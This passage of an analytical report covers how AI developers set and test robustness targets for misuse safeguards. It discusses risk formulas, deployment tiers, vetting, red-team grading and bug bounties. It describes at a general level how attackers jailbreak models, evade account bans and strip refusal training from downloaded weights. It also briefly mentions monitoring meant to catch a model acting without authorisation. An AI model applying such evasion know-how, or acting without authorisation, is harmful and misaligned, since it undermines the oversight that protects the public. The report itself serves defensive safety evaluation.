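| 500 people try each year instead of 50 | 0.1% | 276 |
| Full access adds 0.2 percentage points instead of 2 | 10% | 92 |
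| People persist for 400 hours on average instead of 40 | 1% | 1,842 |

A tenfold error in average persistence changes the target by more than 1,600 hours, but the same error in the number of attackers changes it by only 92 hours, because few attackers persist far beyond the average when persistence is exponentially distributed.

Persistence may also decline more slowly than an exponential curve predicts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, collected estimates of how long a lone attacker would keep working on a biological attack. The experts and forecasters he cites expected about 35% to continue for at least three months and about 1% for at least two years. An exponential curve that matches the first figure falls to 1% after only 13 months and to about 0.02% after two years. Historical cases of bomb plots and biological crimes suggest even more persistence,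 with 5–25% of attackers still working after two years. These figures cover whole projects, so they don't measure how long someone would spend on jailbreaks. But they suggest that the exponential assumption makes the target too lenient, because it underestimates the small group of people who rarely give up.

The benefit of full access should be easier to measure, because researchers can run trials. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, including some without biological safeguards, and the other had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without would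 complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts.

A developer that had relied on those virologists would have set a much stricter target than the trial could justify. But the trial doesn't justify setting *u* at zero for a new AI model, because it had few successes in either group and tested models that are now more than a year old. Success in a laboratory is only part of an attack. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which AI made success five times as likely, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7% a year. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that when an attack requires several stages to succeed, help with the planning adds little if the attacker is still very likely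 to fail at the practical work.

The inputs can also affect one another. Clymer and colleagues fix the number of attempts a year, but Righetti assumes that if AI greatly improved the prospects of people with science degrees, twice as many would try. In the simple formula, a larger *u* would then also increase *A*, and both increases would require a stricter target.

Experts disagree even more about the total risk. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a major outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasts include accidental outbreaks, so a developer would have to separate out deliberate attacks before using them.

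Asking experts directly about the effect of safeguards doesn't solve the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protection against jailbreaks, a requirement to keep model weights private, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, so the three measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But DNA screening makes an attack harder even for someone who has jailbroken the AI model, so it lowers *u* and not *q*. A developer therefore can't tell from the combined estimate how much resistance its own safeguards would need.

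Rare catastrophes make the damage especially hard to estimate. Righetti compares several ways of estimating deaths in an epidemic, most of which give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore comes from extremely unlikely epidemics, larger than any that a deliberate attack has caused.

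His overall estimate shows how much this uncertainty can change a target. If AI helped with both laboratory work and attack planning, with no safeguards, he estimates that lone attackers would cause 14,000 expected deaths a year, up from 2,000 without that help. His 90% interval for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If a developer tolerated 120 added deaths a year, and added deaths were proportional to *q*, the central estimate would require a *q* of at most 1%. The limit would be about 10% at the lower end of the interval and about 0.04% at the upper end.

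A single average also doesn't show what kind of harm the developer accepts. One death every year and a million deaths once in a million years have the same average, but few people would consider them equivalent. Koessler and colleagues note that risk limits in other industries more often combine several pairs of likelihood and severity. A developer could set one limit on the likelihood of incidents that kill more than ten people and a much lower one for those that kill more than a million, then use whichever limit requires more resistance.

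### The value of a rough estimate

A critic could reasonably call the 184-hour figure a guess made to look precise. Clymer and colleagues accept much of this criticism and describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none.

The best argument for their view is that a qualitative judgment needs the same inputs. A reviewer who considers 184 hours of resistance acceptable has some idea, however vague, of how many people would try and how soon they would give up. If a colleague disagrees, neither may know why. Once they write the inputs down, they may find that they disagree only about persistence, with one assuming an average of 40 hours and the other 400. They can then look for evidence on that question. New evidence can bring people closer together. When Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the trial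 results and each other's predictions, the range of their outbreak forecasts narrowed considerably.

Some decisions would also be the same despite very large errors in the estimates. Anterola and colleagues based their estimate on a total cost of cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Across that range, the exposure limit for $1 billion of added damage falls from about 7.4% to 0.74%. Unrestricted public access exceeds the limit at both ends, so their conclusion about it doesn't depend on the exact cost. It is much less certain whether a particular set of safeguards would be sufficient. For biological attacks, they decided that the evidence was too limited to support any numerical threshold, and used the framework only to identify what was missing.

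Developers can respond to uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs, but the caution accumulates. If the developer in the first example triples the number of attackers, the benefit of full access and the average persistence, the target rises from 184 hours to 816. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too much caution built in may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A developer that wants to release a product is more tempted to use too little caution. Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the main arguments against risk limits, though they think fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalise whatever risk it has ended up with. They recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them.

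A developer could follow this advice by calculating the target across the range of plausible inputs before testing begins. If the safeguards meet the strictest target in the range, or miss the most lenient one, the disagreement about inputs doesn't affect the decision. If the result falls in between, the developer has to justify the inputs it prefers, and outsiders can check its reasoning if it publishes those inputs.

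### More severe capabilities

Companies distinguish between degrees of dangerous capability in biology. In the wording Anterola and colleagues compare, OpenAI's High threshold covers enabling novices to create known threats, while its Critical threshold includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and its upper threshold extends to teams backed by experts and to damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

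Help with new threats calls for a stricter target mainly because each success would do more harm. When Righetti adds the ability to discover dangerous new viruses to his scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. A developer that continued to tolerate 120 added deaths a year would have to lower *q* from 1% to 0.24%. If it limited incidents instead, it would lower *q* only to about 0.8%, which would not account for most of the increase in expected deaths.

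Help for experts has a less obvious effect. Experts are much rarer than novices, which reduces *A*. They may also be able to do much of the work without AI, which would reduce *u*. But an AI model that solved the one problem holding them back could raise *u* sharply, and a well-funded team would probably persist longer than a lone novice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five expert teams try each year, full access adds ten percentage points to each team's chance, and a success causes 100 times as much harm as in the first example. To keep the tolerated harm the same, the developer has to lower *T* from 0.01 to 0.0001. *q* can then be at most 0.02%. If the teams are willing to spend 400 hours on average, evasion has to take at least 400 × ln 5,000 ≈ 3,400 hours. The target is more than 18 times as high as before, even though there are a tenth as many attackers.

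The tests would also be less reassuring, because a developer can't assume that its testers are better at evasion than an expert team with its own specialists. Such a team could also divide the work, and ten people working full time could put in 3,400 hours in less than nine weeks. A developer worried about such teams would probably have to restrict who can use the AI model as well as make it hard to jailbreak.

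## How the deployment context raises or lowers the target

A developer can offer one AI model through several products, and each may need a different robustness target. The model's abilities stay the same, but the deployment context changes how many people attack it, how skilled they are, and which safeguards the developer can use.

### The factors in Google's framework

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google can consider a deployment's scope when it judges the residual risk, because small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. A small group of users will usually include fewer attackers, and is less likely to include someone who publishes a jailbreak. With 20 users instead of the 1,000 hobbyists in the earlier example, the yearly chance of that falls from 63% to 2%. Outsiders who read about a jailbreak for a private product also have no account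 to try it on.

Google can also consider how likely people are to attempt misuse, and the record of past incidents. The more likely the attempts, the stronger the safeguards need to be. Developers can count some of the attempts on their own systems. When OpenAI released a specialised cybersecurity model in November 2026, it said it was seeing more attempts to use its models for harm, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

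A record without incidents is much weaker evidence. In the invented example from the previous section, the unprotected model would cause one added incident a year on average. Even at that rate, there is a 5% chance (e⁻³) of three years with no added incidents. The record also comes from older models, which may have been too weak to help anyone cause severe harm.

The remaining factor is which models other companies have released. Google considers a release less likely to materially increase risk if another public model has reached the same capability level with less effective safeguards. This is the most disputed factor, because it lets one company's weaker safeguards count in favour of another company's release.

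For low-risk releases outside the company, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, Google may skip assessing whether the model has reached a capability threshold. It can do so only if the responsible governance function finds that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the threshold. For a Critical Capability Level, the decision still includes a safety case. Google sets no maximum number of testers and no standard for trusting them. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google also doesn't specify who can block a deployment.

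### Five ways to offer the same model

| Deployment | Safeguards the developer can use | Likely attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, limits on use, account bans | The largest group, mostly unskilled, along with many curious users who look for jailbreaks |
| Programming interface | The same, plus checks on the paying customer | Fewer people, but better able to automate their attempts |
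| Vetted professionals | Identity checks, legal agreements, account security and monitoring, often with fewer refusals | Very few, mainly impostors, account thieves and dishonest employees |
| Internal use | Background checks, access restrictions, monitoring | The fewest, with the most skill and knowledge of the system |
| Downloadable weights | Refusal training, which users can undo | Anyone who can run a copy |

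A chatbot's developer controls the whole product and can treat accounts differently. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. The same product can therefore resist misuse more strongly for some accounts than for others, and a red team that tests only the stricter setting would overestimate the resistance of the ordinary one. Bans are a weak safeguard if a banned user can open another free account in minutes.

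A programming interface lets customers connect the model to their own software. The developer may see requests from a business without knowing which of its thousands of users sent them, and banning the business would cut off all of them. Attackers can also write a program that tries hundreds of variations of a request. A target stated only in hours of human work is therefore less informative here than one that also limits the number of attempts.

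A developer can make an interface safer by restricting what it returns. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes how Anthropic has built its model Claude Mythos 5 into security tools that give the user only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability report or a patch. The model rejects requests to carry out an attack. An attacker therefore has fewer ways to get help, although a report of an unrepaired vulnerability could still be useful to them.

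Inside the company, an employee with access to the unprotected version that testers use doesn't need a jailbreak to misuse the model. The number of people with access and the chance that somebody notices misuse therefore matter more than how many hours the safeguards withstand attack. Google requires an acceptable residual risk of misuse only for external deployment. It considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders.

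OpenAI's policy requires safeguards even for internal use of Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model's work. OpenAI designed much of this protection to guard against the model itself acting without authorisation, so it isn't direct evidence that Google's controls on employees are too weak.

### Why downloadable weights defeat the approach

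A developer has no more control over downloaded weights than over stolen ones. A user can train the model to stop refusing and run it without classifiers, monitoring or bans. Novices don't need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves, because one capable person can publish an altered copy for everyone. If the developer discovers a weakness after release, it can release a better version, but it can't patch the copies people already have.

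In the formula, this puts *q*, the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, close to 100%. The developer in the invented example tolerates 0.01 added incidents a year from 50 attackers. With *q* at 100%, it could release the weights only if full access raised each attacker's chance of success by no more than 0.01 / 50, or 0.02 percentage points. The model in the example raises it by 2 percentage points, 100 times that limit.

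The developer could try to make the model less capable, perhaps by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, but this would reduce uplift without making the safeguards harder to evade. The developer would also have to allow for any further training and better tools over the years that copies remain in use.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework nevertheless lets the company accept lower security for the weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". For a model over a misuse threshold, Google would still have to find the residual risk acceptable. Without dependable safeguards, it would have to base that judgment on the other factors, especially the abilities of models that are already public.

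### What vetting can and can't do

Suppose the developer in the example offers its model only to professionals whose identity and work it has checked, and that this reduces the number of attackers from 50 a year to 5. The highest acceptable *q* rises from 1% to 10%:

*q ≤ 0.01 / (5 × 0.02) = 10%*

If attackers persist for 40 hours on average, vetting that keeps out nine in ten of them halves the time that evasion has to take, from 184 hours to about 92 (40 × ln 10).

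If vetting keeps out none of the 50 attackers, safeguards that hold for 92 hours allow 0.1 added incidents a year, ten times the tolerated rate. The result can be nearly as bad if vetting keeps out 45 of them, because the remaining five may be unusually determined. Someone who forges credentials or steals an account has already shown more patience than most. If these five would persist for 400 hours on average, 79% of them would get past the safeguards, causing an expected 0.08 added incidents a year. To meet the original limit, the safeguards would have to hold for 921 hours, five times the target for the public product.

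Professionals also want access because ordinary safeguards block their work, so developers often combine vetting with fewer refusals. If the developer removed the safeguards entirely for approved users, *q* would be 100% for any attacker among them. The developer could then tolerate only half an attacker a year, or one every two years, so the vetting would have to keep out 99% of the original 50. It would need to be as reliable as the safeguards it replaced.

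A check at registration can't achieve this alone. A legitimate security company may employ a dishonest analyst, or a criminal may steal an approved analyst's password. Developers therefore need to monitor approved accounts and suspend them quickly. Doing so lets them correct mistakes in vetting, which they can't do after releasing the weights.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic initially limited all access to Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, for use in defensive cybersecurity. According to the model's system card, it did so because the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic also says there that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so the decision was based on the company's judgment of this model, not on a published release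 condition.

The first users in April 2026 were 11 outside launch partners (including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more, each of which first had to meet security requirements. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such capabilities. But it said general release would require highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet produced.

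One week later, Anthropic announced a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is for trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests and sends them to Claude Opus 4.8. This approach may have been possible so soon because blocking a broad range of requests is easier than distinguishing attackers from defenders within it. Anthropic had described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge.

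Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in October the company expanded its verification programme for security professionals to three access tiers and moved the original partners into one called Specialized Access. Anthropic's later models still come in two forms, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some security customers who already have an exemption can keep it for now, so Anthropic would have no stored record if one of them misused the model.

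OpenAI released a restricted version of Astra to the public in September, after delaying its release to strengthen the safeguards. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get access within days of the first organisations getting it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that this version can review code for security problems and fix them, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program to show that a vulnerability can be exploited.

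OpenAI reserved Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations when Fortune (2026) asked, so outsiders can't check how selective OpenAI was.

Daybreak has two tiers, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much they differed for GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra. Daybreak Blue removed the separate safeguards that screened requests to the general model. Daybreak Red gave access to a specialised model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI counted how many advanced cybersecurity requests each version completed.

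| Version of GPT-5.6 | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| General model with ordinary access | 1.5% |
| General model with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| Specialised model with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Refusal training still blocked nearly all these requests under Blue, while Red depended much more on controlling who had access. OpenAI checks identities, requires legal attestations and monitors use. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to selected Red customers. International Business Times reports that the model still limits requests that could cause severe harm to critical infrastructure and, by default, accepts API requests only from approved networks.

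Vetting the users of a restricted version doesn't lower the robustness target for the public version. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so someone who fully jailbreaks Fable could get much of the help that Anthropic reserves for vetted Mythos users. The public version of Astra raises the same concern.

Selective access also lets the companies decide which defenders can use the best tools, as Axios points out. OpenAI has a commercial reason to grant access widely, since Fortune reports that it regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. But if it is too strict, it may exclude small organisations that badly need the help.

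### The marginal-risk argument

A developer may argue that withholding its model would deprive legitimate users and prevent little harm, because attackers would use another public model that already gives the same help. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a related complaint from TechCrunch. Some security researchers said Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

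The argument is most convincing when the other model is downloadable and just as capable, because attackers can use it without restriction and nobody can withdraw it. But two models that both pass a capability threshold may still differ greatly. Suppose a downloadable model adds one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, and the new model adds two. With 50 attackers, the new model adds 50 × *q* × 0.01 incidents, so the highest acceptable *q* is 2% instead of 1%. The required resistance falls only from 184 hours to 156, and the target disappears only if the new model gives attackers no extra help.

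If the competing model has some safeguards, the developer also needs to know who can evade them. Suppose the two models are equally capable, and 30% of attackers can get past the competitor's safeguards while 10% can get past the new model's. If everyone in the 10% can also get past the competitor's safeguards, the release adds no incidents. If success with one model is independent of success with the other, 7% of attackers will get help only from the new model. With 50 attackers and an uplift of two percentage points, that 7% would cause 0.07 added incidents a year, seven times the tolerated rate. Showing that the competitor's safeguards are weaker is therefore not enough, and the developer would have to test both models with the same red team to find out how far the two groups overlap.

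Timing also affects the target. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. A developer could cite such a forecast as a reason not to wait. Anthropic used the time to give defenders early access, and its first partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Withholding a model for a few months can therefore prevent harm even if competitors later catch up, as long as defenders fix the vulnerabilities they find before then.

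Critics also object that every developer can cite the competitor with the weakest safeguards. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models that are equally easy to misuse. Each can correctly say that improving its own safeguards would achieve little, because attackers would switch to the other four. If all five improved, attackers would have no easier model to switch to. Google recognises a version of this problem in securing model weights and says its recommendations will be effective only if the whole industry adopts them.

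OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) contains a similar clause, but with conditions that Google does not attach to its own factor. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI could meet that last condition with safeguards that resist attack for 11 hours if the competitor's resist for only 10, so most of the restraint has to come from the assessment of overall risk.

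Small additions can also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so if ten developers in turn release models that each add 0.01 incidents a year, every release meets the limit in the example. Together they add 0.1 incidents a year, or one every ten years instead of one every hundred.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. Google already uses one for its misuse capability thresholds, which measure uplift against a world without generative AI, but it compares residual risk with the models that are public at the time. If ten developers instead shared a total allowance of 0.01 incidents a year equally, each could add only 0.001. In the example with 50 attackers, *q* could then be at most 0.1%, and evasion would have to take 276 hours rather than 184. No company can enforce such a total alone, so the developers would have to agree on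 their shares or a regulator would have to set them.

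## How safeguards are tested before release

A target of 184 or 276 hours is useful only if a test can show whether the safeguards meet it. In February 2025, the AI Security Institute proposed a five-step plan for such tests in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, along with a template to help developers apply it.

1. The developer states its requirements. For example, it turns a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. It also names the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
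2. It describes the safeguards it plans to use, although it may keep commercially sensitive details from some of the people involved.
3. It documents evidence that the safeguards work. This can come from red-team exercises on the whole system or on single parts, from existing sets of harmful requests, and from automated tests that use AI. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
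4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks may appear after release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes a justification. The institute sees value in showing this to outsiders for criticism and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

The requirement in step 1 does not state how resistant the safeguards must be or how confident the developer must be that they are, so the developer has to set both before it can judge the evidence in step 5. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of red-teaming research. It argues that researchers should prioritize testing against clear product safety specifications over testing against abstract ethical principles.

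Developers have not settled on a common method. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Clymer and colleagues propose a detailed procedure for a hypothetical developer, which builds on the institute's five steps.

### Writing the requests

Experts on the threat first work out what an attacker would need to ask the model. Their test requests should cover every stage of the attacker's project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. Records from uplift studies can help, because they show what people ask a model when attempting a comparable task.

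Some requests may be too dangerous to show to a red team. The developer can replace them with safer ones, but it has to show that the replacements are a fair substitute. For example, it could show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the replacements as thoroughly as the originals. Another drawback of safer requests is that a tester may be able to find the answers online and so know what a good answer looks like before the model gives one.

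The engineers who build the safeguards should not see the requests or learn how the experts produced them, so that they can't tune the safeguards to the test.

### Collecting and grading the answers

Each red-teamer then tries to get the information that the requests ask for. Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers word a request however they like, take the requests in any order, and combine parts of the model's answers from several conversations. The red-teamers submit the result for a grade between 0 (no help) and 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). They see the grade and move on once it is high enough.

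Comparing jailbroken answers with the unprotected model's answers keeps vague ones from counting as successes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current red-teaming because exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a person could use it. Grading a whole set of answers goes further, but even a grade of 1 doesn't show that a novice could follow the instructions. If the unprotected model makes a mistake, a jailbroken answer that repeats it may still get full marks.

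Anthropic uses a similar method with fixed cut-offs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe testing the company's classifiers with eight target requests. They listed the key information in answers from models without safeguards, then had a language model grade the red-teamers' answers against these lists. An answer succeeded if it reached half the unprotected model's score, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight requests. These cut-offs make results easy to count, but they leave out near misses. An attack that got 45% of the unprotected model's score on each of the eight requests would have no successes, whereas on Clymer and colleagues' scale it would count as 3.6 complete answers.

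An automatic grader also needs checking, because if it marks too harshly, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes calibrating such graders against scores from human experts.

Clymer and colleagues compare three rules for submissions:

- The most realistic rule penalises every wrong submission heavily, because a real novice would lose time by acting on false information.
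- A more cautious rule has no penalty but allows only one submission every five minutes. They choose this rule, which Anthropic had used in a bug bounty.
- The strictest test of the safeguards gives red-teamers the correct answers in advance, so they can see where the model has gone wrong. It also removes any doubt about whether some of them already knew the answers.

Letting red-teamers choose the order also makes the test stricter, since a real attacker can't skip the hard parts of a project. But it can produce misleading totals. Suppose the 50 requests cover five stages of ten requests each, and a red-teamer gets all 20 answers for the two easiest stages and none for the rest. Judged by the total, the attacker is 40% of the way through the project, even though three stages are still completely blocked. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead using the lowest number of requests fulfilled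 in any stage as the score, which here would be zero.

### Adding the time cost of bans

Account bans are awkward to test alongside other safeguards because red-teamers who are repeatedly banned spend less time looking for weaknesses, and their results become more erratic. In the main test, the system therefore notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, so they can keep working but still have a reason to avoid bans.

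A separate red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks that should keep a banned user from opening a new account. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that a real attacker might use but a tester can't. The developer needs to run this test only once for a given set of identity checks, and may be able to use existing studies instead.

The following invented results come from one red-teamer. The separate test has shown that each ban costs an attacker six hours.

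| Requests fulfilled | Hours spent on evasion | Bans so far | Hours including bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 35 | 5 | 65 |
| 5 | 60 | 9 | 114 |
| 10 | 90 | 15 | 180 |

Under the example target, an attack succeeds if it gets more than 5 usable answers within 100 hours. This person has 10 answers after 90 hours of evasion, so the attack would succeed if bans added no time. With six hours added for each ban, the fifth answer comes after 114 hours, and the attack fails. If a new account took only half an hour, the tenth answer would come after 97.5 hours and the attack would succeed.

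The result therefore depends on how well the identity checks work, but GovAI finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and don't fully cover access controls or monitoring. Converting bans into hours is also a simplification. A ban may lead to a police report, which could stop an attacker completely, while a well-funded attacker may lose less time than the testers did.

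Tests also need to account for updates to the safeguards. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request before the next update, so the developer also updates the safeguards whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled three requests. It assumes that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day. This assumption may be too generous to the developer, because an attacker who expects a jailbreak to stop working tomorrow has good reason to collect as many answers as possible today and use them later. Some questions will arise only once the practical work goes wrong, but the attacker could well collect more than three answers in advance.

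### Combining the curves

Plotting requests fulfilled against adjusted hours gives one curve for each red-teamer. The developer combines these curves to estimate how many requests attackers would fulfil in a given amount of time, and extrapolates the estimate beyond the length of the test.

Averaging the red-teamers' results would lose the most important information. If nine out of ten red-teamers get no answers in 100 hours and the tenth gets all 50, the average is five answers each, even though one attacker in ten gets everything. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by keeping the whole distribution.

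Extending the curves is riskier, because a curve that has been flat for 100 hours could jump an hour later if somebody finds a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly because it leaves less to extrapolate. The developer can then put the combined curve into the uplift model to estimate the remaining risk.

### Who the red-teamers are and how they earn money

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to be more competent on average than the novices in the threat model, and to have at least the same resources and a strong motive to succeed. The developer in their example hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and also runs a public bug bounty, because people with different backgrounds will try different approaches. Both groups may use anything a novice could use, including the internet, other AI models and a cash budget. They also get at least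 as much information about the safeguards as attackers will have after release. For example, if the developer plans to publish a description of its classifiers, the red team should get it before the test.

Testers' motivation is harder to ensure than their skill. Employees or shareholders of the developer may not want to delay its product, and anyone can get bored after weeks without a success. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues hires only contractors with no stake in the release, pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and drops those who do much worse than the others. Bounty participants earn money only for the requests they get the model to fulfill.

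Anthropic offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 in the campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It later raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, reduced those for attacks that worked on fewer requests, and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the unprotected model's detail. These changes direct effort towards the most dangerous kind of failure but make testers' income less certain. If a skilled person had a 5% chance of earning $35,000 in 100 hours, their expected pay would be $17.50 an hour. Stronger safeguards would reduce the chance further, so the developer would have to keep raising the reward to attract the same people, a problem it could avoid by paying contractors a wage.

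Anthropic also had to work out which participants were really testing the safeguards, because they had free access to the model and some may have used it for their own purposes. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked by the classifiers. Including ordinary use would have made the safeguards look more thoroughly tested than they were.

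### Separating repair from measurement

After engineers fix the weaknesses a red team found, repeating the same attacks doesn't show how well the safeguards resist new ones. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's requests, except through the routine repairs it would also make after release. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training.

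SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models for biological risks, has rules against this kind of tuning. It gives developers only summary results on its private tests, keeps the solutions and scoring information to itself, and forbids developers from training on any part of the tests. It also adds identifying text to its tasks and checks whether any of them have leaked publicly.

Such secrecy would make it hard for a developer to fix anything. The simplest solution is to run two rounds. In one, red-teamers report everything they find and engineers make fixes. In the other, the developer only measures robustness, preferably with different people and new requests. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced four of its eight questions and gave participants the old ones and the grading criteria for practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the submissions.

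### Outside testers, bug bounties and automated attacks

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a good result. A government body can also use security information that a company doesn't have. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the AI Security Institute repeatedly tested safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the institute versions of the models that didn't refuse requests and let it read the reasoning of the program that monitored for misuse. With this access, testers could see more of the system's inner workings than an ordinary attacker could, and they found more than a dozen weaknesses, which led to repairs. The institute still considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

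A bug bounty brings in more people, with more varied skills, than a developer could hire. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have said that bounties could be useful for dealing with safeguard weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But a bounty without any successful reports is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or few people may have tried seriously. To tell which, the developer needs to know how many hours people spent on failed attempts, but people have little reason to report those.

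Automated attacks are fast and repeatable. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, used them to compare several companies' models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its system can try thousands of plausible jailbreaks quickly, and FAR.AI thinks it could handle millions. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that developers can meet with publicly described defences, but warns that a model can meet it and still not be secure, since the tests leave out some types of jailbreak and some kinds of harm. Cunningham and colleagues consider regular human red-teaming essential because they found that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up with safeguards that fit a limited set of cases.

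The AI Security Institute has piloted a way to combine automated and human testing when time is short. It starts with automated tests that take a few days. If these produce worrying results, it spends one or two weeks on tests that include some work by experts, and then, if necessary, several weeks on full red-teaming. This saves effort, but testing could end too soon if the automated tests miss a problem, and the institute says it doesn't yet know how often that would happen. A developer with a robustness target for a dangerous model should therefore still run human tests when the automated tests find nothing worrying.

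These testers can't help the public judge a release if the developer controls what they may say. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says that researchers must be accepted into OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can't see the grading criteria, and they need express consent to publish. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for repairs. A developer has legitimate reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it could still guarantee in the contract that testers may say the safeguards missed the target. SecureBio's practices include independent reports when results are suitable for publication.

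### What can invalidate a result

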